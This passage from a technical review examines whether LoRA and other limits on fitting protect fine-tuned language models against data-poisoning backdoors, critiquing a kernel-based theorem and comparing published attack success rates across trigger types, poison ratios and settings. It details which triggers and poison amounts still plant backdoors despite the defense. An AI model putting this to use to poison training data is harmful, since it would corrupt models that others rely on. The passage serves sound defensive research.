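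The same formula shows that the theorem's conditions are too loose. AᵀA − I has a positive eigenvalue whenever the upper limit exceeds 1, which happens even at low rank if σ² is just below 1/n. With the standard variance, it happens once the rank exceeds about 54% of the layer's width, or about 550 in BERT-large. Liang and colleagues also state that the two kernels are equal when r = n and σ² = 1/n, but this holds only on average over random draws of A. In any single draw, the eigenvalues of AᵀA range from about 0 to 4. Few people use such high ranks. At ordinary ranks and the standard variance, the corrected theorem still supports the claim that LoRA starts with a smaller kernel.

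A more practical problem is that the comparison leaves out the scaling factor α/r, which multiplies LoRA's kernel by (α/r)². With the common choice α = 2r, the kernel is four times as large, and the first group of eigenvalues rises from −2/3 to about +1/3. LoRA then learns faster than full fine-tuning in its eight directions but still can't learn in the other 1,016.

### From fewer directions to a weaker backdoor

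To get from the kernel to backdoors, Liang and colleagues use it to build an information matrix and summarize that matrix's eigenvalues, λ, in two numbers:

information bits = ½ Σ log λ, over the positive eigenvalues

Rényi entropy = log(Σ λ^β) / (1 − β), for a chosen β

They conclude that neither the information bits nor the entropy can be higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. They interpret fewer information bits as less room for a backdoor, which makes LoRA more robust. They interpret lower entropy as less ability to fit clean and poisoned samples together, which makes LoRA more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning.

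The conclusion about information bits follows if both matrices have the same number of positive eigenvalues, because each of LoRA's is then at most as large as its counterpart. It can fail if LoRA has fewer, because eigenvalues below 1 have negative logarithms and losing one raises the total. For example, if full fine-tuning has eigenvalues of 4 and 0.01, the result is −1.6 with natural logarithms. If LoRA loses the small one and keeps a third of the large one, its result is higher, at +0.14, even though it has lost a direction. The conclusion about entropy also doesn't always follow, because with this formula smaller eigenvalues lower the entropy only if β is below 1. The number of blocked directions is therefore a better argument for LoRA than either information bits or entropy.

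Even that argument applies equally to the trigger and the task. A is initialized randomly, so it is as likely to block directions that carry sentiment as directions that carry "cf". On average, r/(3n) of an input's kernel with itself remains, which is 1/384 for BERT-large at rank 8. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, and ignoring α/r, a LoRA layer would at first learn both the task and the trigger about 384 times more slowly than a fully trainable layer. Slower training can protect the victim if the model learns the task before the trigger, but that order is not part of the theory.

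In *LoRA Security*, a short summary of the work, Liang (2026) argues that LoRA should weaken triggers in particular because backdoors are inherently high-rank signals. This is doubtful for simple triggers. A rank-1 correction could encode a word trigger if the single row of A responded to "cf" and the single column of B pushed the output toward the target label. Wu and colleagues also treat the trigger as the simpler of the two things to learn. A style or a syntactic template may need more directions, because many different words and constructions signal it.

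### What the infinite-width assumption leaves out

The neural tangent kernel gives exact predictions for infinitely wide networks. In these networks, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel stays constant and depends only on the architecture and the variance of the starting weights. The calculation for LoRA therefore treats A as fixed at its random starting values.

In a real network, B is no longer zero after the first step, so A begins to receive gradients too. This adds a second term to the layer's kernel, BBᵀ times x · x′, which contains the full similarity between the two inputs, unfiltered by A. LoRA can then learn from features in any of the 1,024 input directions, including the 1,016 that were blocked at the start. It can still shift the output along at most eight directions, but learning a simple trigger requires only one.

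Liang and colleagues apply the theory to pretrained models by relying on an earlier finding that a language model stays close to the constant-kernel regime during prompt-based fine-tuning. There, the victim phrases classification as filling in a blank, so the model can use its existing output layer. The finding doesn't cover conventional classifiers, which get a new output layer with random weights. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

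The team concedes that real LoRA training doesn't strictly follow this regime. In its theory, robustness depends on the initial variance of A, but in its experiments with untargeted poisoning, that variance had no obvious relation to how much damage the poisoning did.

### Tests on BERT-large

Liang and colleagues did their main experiments with BERT-large on six GLUE tasks and also tested LLaMA-3.2-3B. They used LoRA at rank 8 and repeated each run with five random seeds. On triggered inputs, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning by up to 30%.

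Their measure is accuracy on triggered inputs, the share that the model still labels correctly, so a higher number is better for the victim. This accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) don't always add up to 100%, because the accuracy can include inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's target. On an evenly split two-class test set, for example, a perfect backdoor leaves this accuracy at 50% rather than 0%.

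In the additional attacks, the accuracies of the two training methods were 75.34% and 85.51% with a style trigger, and 51.37% and 53.13% with an instruction-level attack. If the test set is evenly split and the model labels every input of the target class correctly, these would correspond to ASRs of about 49% and 29% for the style trigger, and about 97% and 94% for the instruction-level attack. The choice of training method would then have made a real difference against the style trigger but almost none against the instruction-level attack.

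The two methods also used different learning rates, which is normal practice, but the theory compares them at the same rate. The learning rate multiplies the kernel, so tripling it for LoRA would cancel the factor of one third in the directions that LoRA can use. The experiments therefore don't isolate the effect of low rank. A better test would train models with both methods at a range of learning rates and compare their ASRs at equal clean accuracy.

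### LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate

Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base with full fine-tuning and with three PEFT methods, using a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and ten epochs for every run. Each PEFT method had a bottleneck of 8. The table averages their results over all 16 combinations of four datasets and four triggers.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Combinations with ASR above 50% |
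|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.1 | 84.3 | 15 |
| Prefix-tuning | 92.0 | 65.9 | 12 |
| LoRA | 89.9 | 55.4 | 10 |
| Adapter | 86.5 | 45.2 | 7 |

LoRA had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in 15 of the 16 combinations, and in the other one both reached 100%. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' claim that LoRA has a relative advantage. But the average ASR with LoRA was still above 50%, and the results for individual attacks ranged from complete protection to none. On AG News, the word trigger's ASR fell from 51.25% to 3.28%, about the level of a clean model, while the syntactic trigger's fell only from 99.47% to 98.16%.

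The methods with lower ASRs also had lower accuracy. The most extreme case was on Lingspam, the email dataset, where LoRA cut the sentence trigger's ASR from 86.11% to 1.24% but lowered accuracy by 9 points. One would expect this pattern if the four methods differ mainly in how closely they fit the data in ten epochs. The shared learning rate was low for LoRA, at a fifteenth of what Zhu and colleagues used with their bottleneck network.

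GPT2-XL lost considerable accuracy when trained with LoRA but still learned most of the backdoor, which is a further reason to doubt that low rank is enough. Wu and colleagues used a bottleneck of only 2 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Averaged over the four triggers on SST-2, the ASR fell from 93.8% to 79.6%, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 87.8%.

The results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2 allow a rough comparison at equal accuracy. Zhu and colleagues slowed full fine-tuning by lowering its learning rate to 5×10⁻⁷, and Wu and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA at 2×10⁻⁵, both for ten epochs:

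| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | LoRA | 91.87 | 63.05 |
| Sentence | Slowed full fine-tuning | 91.60 | 60.75 |
| Style | LoRA | 91.54 | 67.33 |
| Style | Slowed full fine-tuning | 91.76 | 42.21 |

Slowed full fine-tuning did about as well as LoRA against the sentence trigger and much better against the style trigger. The groups may have used different triggers, so the size of the gap on the style trigger is uncertain. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that LoRA protects better than full fine-tuning once both models have learned the task equally well. LoRA's advantage in tests at a single learning rate may come mostly from learning more slowly.

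### Why a smaller kernel can still leave a working backdoor

An attack succeeds if the trigger outweighs the review's sentiment even slightly. Suppose full fine-tuning gives the trigger "cf" a weight of +12 and a negative review −4, while LoRA gives them +6 and −3. The LoRA model has learned the trigger half as strongly, and a measure based on weight updates would show this difference. But both models label the review "positive", so the attack succeeds on both.

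The number of layers is another reason. The theorem covers one layer, but the kernel of the whole network sums the contributions of all layers, and the gaps in one layer's random projection differ from those in the next. This supports the objection by Zhu and colleagues that LoRA only limits the rank of each matrix separately.

Training settings also affect how much LoRA protects against backdoors. Zhu and colleagues saw it fail at a normal setting, which lets the model learn its task well, and the sentiment task leaves plenty of capacity for learning a trigger. Wu and colleagues' LoRA runs gave more protection on SST-2, but at a learning rate so low that BERT lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy. They argue that reducing capacity with PEFT methods requires tuning the settings carefully to each attack, which a victim who doesn't know the attack can't do.

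Wu and colleagues also tracked how closely BERT's outputs matched the labels on triggered samples. LoRA delayed this match compared with training without a defense. But even after they added scaling to help the model learn the task, BERT's outputs partly converged on the attacker's label.

### Rank and initialization

The theory predicts that a higher rank helps an attacker who plants a backdoor but hurts one who only wants to lower accuracy, because it gives the model more directions in which to fit both kinds of sample. Liang and colleagues tested ranks from 4 to 512 and summarized the outcome as "higher rank helps", which agrees with the theory for untargeted poisoning but not for backdoors. Lelle's results on Qwen 2.5 do agree with the theory for backdoors, since raising the rank from 8 to 16 roughly doubled the ASR.

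Raising the rank also makes LoRA learn faster or slower, depending on how α is set. For a typical input, the starting kernel is proportional to r × (α/r)². Going from rank 4 to rank 512 therefore makes the kernel 128 times larger if the victim keeps α/r constant, but 128 times smaller if the victim keeps α constant. With plain gradient descent, two people could run the same sweep and find opposite effects of rank on the backdoor because they set α differently. Adam would weaken this effect but not remove it.

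Early in training, the starting variance of A affects only how fast the model learns, not the number of directions it can learn in. Doubling every entry of A quadruples the starting kernel, which has the same effect on plain gradient descent as quadrupling B's learning rate. The theory therefore predicts that a smaller variance makes backdoors harder to plant. But Liang reports that the effect of initialization on robustness is not monotonic in practice, so a victim can't count on a smaller variance for more protection.

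*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* also questions the importance of rank. It studies models whose pretrained weights already contain a backdoor, and attributes LoRA's failure to forget the backdoor more to weak and poorly aligned updates than to low rank.

### The price in untargeted poisoning

An attacker can make a model worse without using a trigger by flipping labels at random. Liang and colleagues found that this harms LoRA more than full fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to LoRA's lower entropy and say that full fine-tuning has more freedom to overwrite the false signals.

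This is surprising because, in Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels hurt BERT mostly when it memorized them late in training. A method that fits its training data less closely should memorize fewer wrong labels, so LoRA should have an advantage here too.

Slow learning is a possible explanation. If an attacker flips 30% of the labels in a two-class dataset, the initial pull toward the task falls to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its normal strength, by the same calculation as in the two-feature example, so the model starts learning the task 2.5 times more slowly. Full fine-tuning may still have enough steps to finish, but a LoRA run that was barely long enough on clean data would end too early. If this is the cause, every defense that slows training should have the same problem. A victim could fix it by training longer, but the model might then learn a trigger.

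Label flipping is easier to notice than a backdoor because it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A victim with a small set of trusted labels can detect this drop before using the model, but the same check would miss a backdoor.

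## What limited fitting costs and how to choose the setting

Zhu and colleagues report that their restraints cut the attack success rate (ASR) while only slightly hurting accuracy, but the relative increase in errors can be large. When they lowered the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁷ against the style trigger, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.23% to 91.76%. On the 1,821 test reviews, errors rose from 105 to 150, an increase of 43%.

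The same conversion for all the sweeps against sentence and style triggers gives:

| Restraint | Trigger | Errors at the loosest setting (%) | Errors at the tightest setting (%) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, 32 to 1 | Sentence | 5.44 | 7.19 | 32% |
| Bottleneck, 32 to 1 | Style | 5.33 | 8.57 | 61% |
| Epochs, 15 to 1 | Sentence | 5.38 | 9.23 | 72% |
| Epochs, 15 to 1 | Style | 5.71 | 6.21 | 9% |
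| Learning rate, 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁷ | Sentence | 5.22 | 8.40 | 61% |
| Learning rate, 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁷ | Style | 5.77 | 8.24 | 43% |

The only setting that lost little accuracy, a single epoch against the style trigger, still left an attack success rate (ASR) of 61.84%. If the accuracy of a filter that checks a million posts a day fell by 2.5 points, it would make about 25,000 more mistakes a day. The victim also loses accuracy on every dataset, including those that nobody has poisoned.

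Sentiment is an easy task for a pretrained model, and limiting the fit can reduce accuracy more on other tasks. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to follow instructions for many tasks. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%, and dividing the learning rate by ten lowered it by 8.0%.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, searched for ordinary training settings that make backdoors harder to plant. On five datasets, the settings they found lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The smallest drop was on the only text dataset, RTE, where BERT decides whether one passage follows from another. But the RTE test set had only about 166 examples, so 1.3 points is a difference of two answers. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, forcing the attacker to poison about nine times as much data lowered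 accuracy by 15 points, and forcing them to poison about 100 times as much lowered it by 42 points.

### Rare patterns that the victim wants

A low learning rate or a narrow bottleneck makes a model slower to learn any pattern that appears in only a few samples, whether or not an attacker wrote them. Suppose a gas supplier fine-tunes a model to sort customer messages, and a few dozen training examples teach it to mark any message that mentions a smell of gas as urgent, even if the rest of the message is calm. This rule has the same structure as a backdoor, because a rare phrase overrides the rest of the text and leads to a fixed label.

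Zhu and colleagues measured this side effect with their mixture of 6,920 film reviews and 464 news items. The news items made up 6.3% of the data, a smaller share than the poison did in most of their experiments.

| Training | Setting | Accuracy on reviews (%) | Accuracy on news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with bottleneck | Width 32 | 94.56 | 95.42 |
| LoRA with bottleneck | Width 6 | 93.47 | 89.82 |
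| LoRA with bottleneck | Width 1 | 92.20 | 71.21 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10 epochs | 94.95 | 92.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 93.68 | 83.92 |
| Full fine-tuning | Learning rate 5×10⁻⁶ | 94.23 | 93.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | Learning rate 1×10⁻⁶ | 93.41 | 78.82 |
| Full fine-tuning | Learning rate 5×10⁻⁷ | 91.93 | 69.13 |

Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 increased errors on the reviews by 43%, but errors on the news items rose more than sixfold. The defense could therefore greatly increase errors on a small but important category in a victim's data.

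Overall accuracy can hide much of this loss. In a validation set with the same proportions as the training data, accuracy would fall only from 94.6% to 90.9%, so the victim could easily miss the 24-point drop on news. To notice it, they would have to measure each category separately, which requires knowing in advance which categories matter.

The news items were not especially scarce. If the four topics were equally common, each had 116 examples. In one experiment by Tänzer and colleagues, BERT's performance on a rare category of name leveled off at about 100 examples. For rarer categories, the same team added a component that compares each word with the average representation of each category, which considerably improved results on imbalanced data. Such a component could recover some of the performance lost by limiting fitting, but it might also make a trigger easier to learn.

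### Evidence on minority classes

The most direct test of the trade-off is on images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and searched for settings that resist backdoors. The settings they found lowered accuracy on cats. The researchers had expected this, because a model that doesn't learn from unusual samples has trouble learning both triggers and rare classes.

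For language models, the evidence comes from studies of LoRA that did not involve backdoors. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and cut one group of samples to various fractions of the other's size. The model made more errors on the smaller group, and the gap was much wider at lower ranks. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026), which tested a language model and an image model, found that uneven training data hurt most at small ranks. By rank 64, mildly uneven data gave about the same validation accuracy as balanced data.

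Das and colleagues also tested a generative task. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B on harmless completions of prompts about gender and sexuality, to stop the models from producing toxic ones. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic completions, but low-rank LoRA left most of them. Limited fitting is therefore a poor choice when fine-tuning is meant to change what a model already does.

In other studies, LoRA sometimes matched or beat full fine-tuning on fairness and rare classes. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared the two methods across genders, races and religions, using two image models and two language models with 7 billion parameters. LoRA made some disparities worse, but in many cases it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. *FairLoRA* (2024) found similarly mixed results with image models. *Cross-Prompt Inference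 Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found that rank-16 LoRA recognized more of the rare classes in a dataset of bird species than full fine-tuning did.

These findings are compatible if the degree of fitting matters more than the use of LoRA. A rank-16 run at a normal learning rate may still fit its data closely. It also matters whether the minority needs its own rule. A model that has learned to recognize positive reviews can apply the same features to reviews by a small group of writers, but it can't use them to sort news by topic. The supplier's rule about gas resembles the news items, so the mixture is the better guide to what would happen to it.

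### The comparison with other defenses

Zhu and colleagues compared limited fitting on SST-2 with four defenses that look for suspicious words or samples. Besides ONION, they tested BKI, STRIP and RAP. BKI removes samples containing words that influence the model's output unusually strongly. STRIP and RAP disturb each text and flag it if the output hardly changes, because a trigger tends to hold the output in place. Each cell gives accuracy followed by ASR, in percent:

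| Defense | Word | Sentence | Syntactic | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 92.42 / 10.20 | 93.68 / 99.89 | 92.75 / 86.29 | 93.47 / 81.58 |
| BKI | 94.29 / 76.75 | 94.56 / 100.00 | 93.74 / 93.09 | 94.18 / 80.48 |
| STRIP | 94.07 / 99.12 | 94.34 / 100.00 | 93.85 / 89.47 | 94.07 / 85.09 |
| RAP | 94.29 / 82.89 | 93.74 / 87.61 | 93.52 / 91.67 | 86.00 / 85.53 |
| Limited fitting | 94.23 / 7.89 | 92.81 / 42.21 | 91.98 / 42.11 | 91.76 / 42.21 |

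The bottom row combines different restraints. The sentence and syntactic results match the bottleneck of width 1, while the style result matches full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷. (That both ASRs are 42.21% is a coincidence.) With the bottleneck, the style trigger's ASR was 60.86%. The word result matches neither LoRA at width 1 nor the adapter at width 4, so it seems to come from another setting. To pick the right restraint for each column, a victim would have to know which kind of trigger the attacker used.

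Mixing the settings makes limited fitting look only moderately better. If the victim had used LoRA with a width of 1 against all four triggers, the average ASR would have been 39.2% instead of 33.6%. That is still below the 69.5% average for ONION, the best of the other defenses, although ONION does slightly better against the word trigger.

A bigger concern is that the baselines may have been weak. ONION, STRIP and RAP normally inspect texts when the model is in use, and Wu and colleagues list all three as post-training defenses, but Zhu and colleagues adapted them to clean the training data. Wu and colleagues got much better results with STRIP and RAP against a sentence trigger. On BERT, STRIP left an ASR of 28.62% and RAP 27.19%, both with accuracy above 91%. The models and trigger sentences differ, but these figures are a reason to doubt limited fitting's large lead in the sentence column.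 Its lead against paraphrases is more reliable, since STRIP and RAP left ASRs of 79% to 91% on the syntactic and style triggers in Wu and colleagues' tests too.

Zhu and colleagues report no error bars, explaining in their publication checklist that the performance of the defense is "significant enough". That is reasonable for a fall from 100% to 42%, because the ASR is measured on the negative reviews, about half of the test set, and with some 900 reviews its standard error is less than 2 points. But this standard error reflects only the choice of test reviews. Two training runs with different random seeds might learn the trigger to quite different degrees, especially at a setting where the backdoor is just beginning to work, and a victim who trains one model needs to know how bad an unlucky run can be.

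### Settings that depend on the attack

Zhu and colleagues' sweeps over epochs support Wu and colleagues' objection that the settings need tuning to each attack. The learning rate was 2×10⁻⁵ against word and style triggers but 5×10⁻⁶ against syntactic and sentence triggers, so one epoch limited fitting four times as strongly against the latter two. If a victim used the style-trigger setting, one epoch at 2×10⁻⁵, and the attacker had used a sentence trigger, the backdoor would probably survive. The product of learning rate and steps would be twice as large as in the two-epoch run at 5×10⁻⁶, which left the sentence trigger with an ASR of 86.95%.

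Settings don't carry over reliably between models either. When Wu and colleagues used the same adapter setting on two sizes of RoBERTa, the smaller model reached accuracies of 89% to 91% on SST-2, but the larger one reached only 58% to 70%. The victim can at least see this failure in the clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' own method uses one setting per model for all attacks, but they acknowledge that finding suitable scaling factors for a new model requires preliminary training runs.

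*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) examined fine-pruning, a defense that removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Fine-pruning worked against a published backdoor in an image model but failed when the researchers trained the same backdoor with different settings. A limit on fitting that works against a few standard attacks may fail in the same way.

### Choosing by clean accuracy

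A victim who doesn't know the trigger has to choose a setting by clean accuracy alone, usually by keeping the model with the highest validation accuracy. *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective* treats this rule as a defense against poison that ruins overall accuracy, where it makes sense because the damage lowers validation accuracy. The rule did nothing against the backdoor attack by Wallace and colleagues, which left accuracy almost intact.

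A more cautious victim could set an accuracy budget and choose the tightest restraint that stays within it. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) applied a 2% limit to defenses for image models and found that a larger allowance weakened the backdoor further. Zhu and colleagues did not test such a rule, but their published sweeps show what it would have chosen:

| Sweep | ASR at the highest accuracy (%) | ASR at the tightest setting within 2 points of it (%) |
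|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, sentence trigger | 100.00 | 42.21 |
| Bottleneck, style trigger | 85.96 | 61.51 |
| Epochs, sentence trigger | 99.89 | 86.95 |
| Epochs, style trigger | 87.28 | 61.84 |
| Learning rate, sentence trigger | 99.89 | 94.08 |
| Learning rate, style trigger | 77.85 | 61.18 |

Choosing the setting with the highest accuracy would have left a strong backdoor every time. The budget helps, but it still leaves an ASR above 60% in five of the six sweeps. Even the best result depends on luck. If the model of width 1 had made five more mistakes on the test set, it would have fallen outside the budget, and the selected width would have been 4, with an ASR of 98.36%.

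Another option is to stop training when validation accuracy levels off. Wallace and colleagues' curves support this, since accuracy flattened while the attack was still getting stronger. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, however, the rule would have failed against the sentence trigger. Going from one epoch to two raised accuracy by 2.26 points, so a victim would have had good reason to continue, and by then the ASR was already 86.95%. With the style trigger, the second epoch added only 0.22 points, so the victim could have stopped after the first, with an ASR of 61.84%. These were separate runs, not checkpoints of a single run, so they only approximate what the rule would do. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* gives no formula for how much accuracy to give up and leaves that to the victim as a "judgment call".

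All of these rules also need validation data that the attacker hasn't touched. If the victim validates on part of the downloaded dataset, the attacker's labels count as correct, so learning the trigger raises the score. Suppose 10% of the validation samples contain the sentence trigger and have flipped labels. The model with a bottleneck of 32 would score about 95.1%, and the one with a bottleneck of 1 about 87.7%. The gap between them, which is less than 2 points on clean reviews, would grow to more than 7, giving the victim a strong reason to choose the backdoored model.

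Blind selection is easier when a defense works over a wide range of settings. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a method that removes suspicious directions from a trained model. The victim adjusts it by watching performance on a small clean dataset, which is fairly safe because the ASR stayed at 0% across a broad range of one main setting while image caption quality hardly changed. Limited fitting has no such range in the sentence-trigger results, where narrowing the bottleneck from 4 to 1 changed accuracy by about 1 point and the ASR by 56 points.

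### Planting a trigger to test the settings

A victim who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure its ASR, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have the victim plant a trigger of their own and measure that one's ASR instead. The victim adds an artificial pattern to a few training samples and gives them all the same label. The pattern covers 5% of each of these inputs, and for text it is a repeated token that ordinary writing never uses.

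The victim first finds settings that give good accuracy and measures their resistance point, the share of the data that must contain the planted trigger for its ASR to get about halfway to its maximum. Next, the victim plants the trigger in twice that share and searches over learning rates, batch sizes, optimizers and other common settings. One version of the search looks for the settings that maximize

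α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × ASR of the planted trigger

The victim sets the weight α according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose for a lower ASR. For example, someone who would accept a 3-point drop in accuracy to lower the ASR by 100 points sets α to 100/103, or about 0.97. At that weight, the two changes cancel out exactly, so the search accepts any setting that loses less accuracy per point of ASR reduction.

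This is the best-tested blind rule, although most of the tests were on images. It raised the resistance point by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 across the five datasets, and by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 for four realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. The search is slow because it trains roughly 500 models. For BERT on RTE, this takes about 100 hours on one graphics processor, at 12 minutes per model.

The method assumes that the planted trigger is easier to learn than any realistic trigger, and therefore that settings which resist it will also resist realistic ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a real attacker would use a smaller trigger, because a large enough pattern can fool a model without any poisoning. This argument is less convincing for text, where syntactic and style triggers rewrite the whole sentence and still look natural. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test the chosen settings against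 such triggers.

A higher resistance point also doesn't mean the model resists every amount of poison. On RTE, which has 2,490 training samples, the search raised the resistance point from about 10 poisoned samples to 39. Most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments used a poisoning ratio of 10%, which would be 249 samples on RTE.

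## How stronger triggers and more poison offset the defense

Limiting the fit works only if the model learns the task well before it learns the trigger. The victim controls the training, but the attacker decides how many samples to poison, what the trigger looks like and whether to change the labels. Each of these choices affects how early in training the model learns the trigger.

### More poisoned samples

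Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio on SST-2 while keeping their tightest restraint, LoRA with a bottleneck dimension of 1. Accuracy and ASR are in percent:

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned samples | Word trigger: accuracy | Word trigger: ASR | Syntactic trigger: accuracy | Syntactic trigger: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 173 | 92.53 | 10.20 | – | – |
| 5% | 346 | 92.64 | 10.96 | – | – |
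| 7.5% | 519 | 92.42 | 11.51 | – | – |
| 10% | 692 | 92.48 | 11.62 | 91.98 | 42.11 |
| 12.5% | 865 | 90.66 | 14.47 | 91.93 | 48.36 |
| 15% | 1,038 | – | – | 91.82 | 53.84 |
| 17.5% | 1,211 | – | – | 91.60 | 61.62 |
| 20% | 1,384 | – | – | 91.65 | 65.90 |

With the word trigger, four times as much poison raised the ASR by only 1.4 points, from 10.20% to 11.62%. A clean BERT scores about 9% to 12% on this test, so there may have been no backdoor. The ASR of 14.47% at the highest ratio is slightly above that range, but accuracy fell by almost 2 points in the same run. If all the extra mistakes were on negative reviews, those mistakes alone would raise the ASR by nearly 4 points.

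The syntactic trigger's ASR rose by about 2.4 points for every additional percentage point of poison. Accuracy hardly changed, so the victim would have had no warning. A clean BERT's ASR for this trigger is 25.5% to 32.5%. If RoBERTa's is similar, then at a poison ratio of 10% the backdoor flipped 14% to 22% of the reviews that a clean model would have classified correctly, and at 20% it flipped about half of them.

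The true floor for a heavily restrained RoBERTa could be higher or lower. Shen and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older and weaker kind of network, which had a floor of 47.59% for the syntactic trigger on SST-2. But the floor can't explain why the ASR kept rising with more poison while accuracy stayed almost constant.

At a poisoning ratio of 10%, where the team tested both triggers, the triggers' attack success rates (ASRs) differed by 30 points. Subtracting a clean BERT's ASR from each reduces the gap to 10–14 points. The syntactic trigger was still harder to suppress, but much of its apparent advantage comes from paraphrases that also mislead clean models.

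Adding poison makes the model learn the trigger faster and, if the poisoned samples are mislabeled, learn the task more slowly. In the two-feature example, raising the poison ratio from 10% to 20% makes the trigger's initial learning speed, relative to the task's, 2.7 times as high. Trusted samples don't fully remove this effect. When Wu and colleagues raised the poison ratio against MuScleLoRA, the attack success rate rose gradually on BERT-base but only fluctuated on BERT-large.

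Attack success can also rise abruptly as poisoned samples are added. In Lelle's experiments with rank-16 LoRA on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, up to 10 poisoned samples had no visible effect, but the average ASR was 31.1% with 15 samples, 72.8% with 20 and 93.9% with 24. Results in the middle of this range varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points across three runs at 22 samples. A victim who tested a setting against 10 poisoned samples would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

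Larger models may need even less poison. Five poisoned samples produced an ASR of 58% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen but had no effect on the smaller model.

### Triggers that change more of the text

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the syntactic trigger is harder to suppress than a word trigger because it changes the whole sentence rather than one place in it. They explain the blended image trigger the same way.

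A paraphrase changes the word order, the grammar and many of the words, so the pretrained model may represent poisoned reviews differently from ordinary ones even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect that difference to a label, which requires little change to the weights. A single odd token in a long text makes a smaller difference, which fine-tuning would have to amplify first.

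The results for ordinary LoRA from Wu and colleagues allow a check, because their four datasets contain texts of very different lengths. These are ASRs for BERT-base in percent, with a tenth of the data poisoned:

| Dataset | Average length in words | Word | Sentence | Syntactic | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 13 | 54.18 | 93.16 | 72.22 | 49.85 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 65.57 | 96.16 | 52.96 | 57.24 |
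| AG News | 38 | 3.28 | 100.00 | 98.16 | 77.76 |
| Lingspam | 695 | 0.00 | 1.24 | 27.69 | 37.10 |

The emails in Lingspam fit the explanation best. Only the two paraphrasing attacks had a noticeable effect, and they rewrote every sentence, whereas an inserted word or sentence is a tiny part of a 695-word email. However, LoRA lost 4 to 14 points of accuracy on the emails, and it lost the most in the runs with the lowest ASRs, so those models may have learned less overall.

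The other three datasets don't fit so well, because the fixed sentence had the highest ASR on all of them. Its five words, "I watch this 3D movie", make up about a fifth of a typical SST-2 review after insertion, but the rest of the review stays the same. A plausible reason for its success is that the sentence is identical in every poisoned sample, so all those samples push the weights in much the same direction. Paraphrases differ from one another, and some fail to follow the intended template or style. The blended image trigger covers the whole input and is also identical every time, which may be why it was so hard to stop.

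Clean models' errors complicate the comparison further. On SST-2, subtracting the ASRs that Cui and colleagues measured on a clean BERT leaves about 53 points for the word trigger, 81 for the sentence trigger, 20 for the syntactic trigger and 28 for the style trigger. By this measure, BERT learned the single word better than either paraphrase trigger. On AG News, the syntactic trigger's ASR on a clean BERT is about 6% or less, so its 98.16% ASR comes almost entirely from the backdoor, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' failure on that dataset.

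Results for RoBERTa-large on SST-2 are easier to interpret because LoRA didn't reduce accuracy when the trigger was a rare word. The ASR was 11.73% and accuracy was 95.55%, more than a percentage point above the undefended model's. The same LoRA setting left ASRs of 57.24% for the syntactic trigger, 73.03% for the style trigger and 92.21% for the sentence trigger. Limited fitting can therefore block a rare-word trigger without reducing accuracy and still let the model learn a fixed-sentence trigger almost perfectly.

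Making a trigger longer doesn't always make it easier to learn. Lelle also tried a phrase of common English words about twice as long as the original trigger. With 25 poisoned samples, its average ASR was 79.4%, compared with 100% for the original, which contained the rare token "RFC". A rare token is a distinctive signal because clean samples almost never contain it.

Zhou and colleagues list other kinds of trigger, including misspelled words, changed punctuation and whole topics. Zhu and colleagues tested none of these, so a victim can't assume that a setting chosen for rare-word triggers would also work against these other kinds.

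### Clean-label attacks

Clean-label poisoning is harder to notice than flipped labels, but limited fitting seems to work better against it. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, compared full fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA on OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned only SST-2 reviews that already had the target label:

| Trigger | Poisoned samples | ASR, full fine-tuning (%) | ASR, LoRA (%) |
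|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1,000 | 99.23 | 15.51 |
| Fixed sentence | 1,000 | 99.78 | 78.22 |
| Syntactic | 300 | 99.01 | 81.08 |
| Prompt | 500 | 99.89 | 37.84 |

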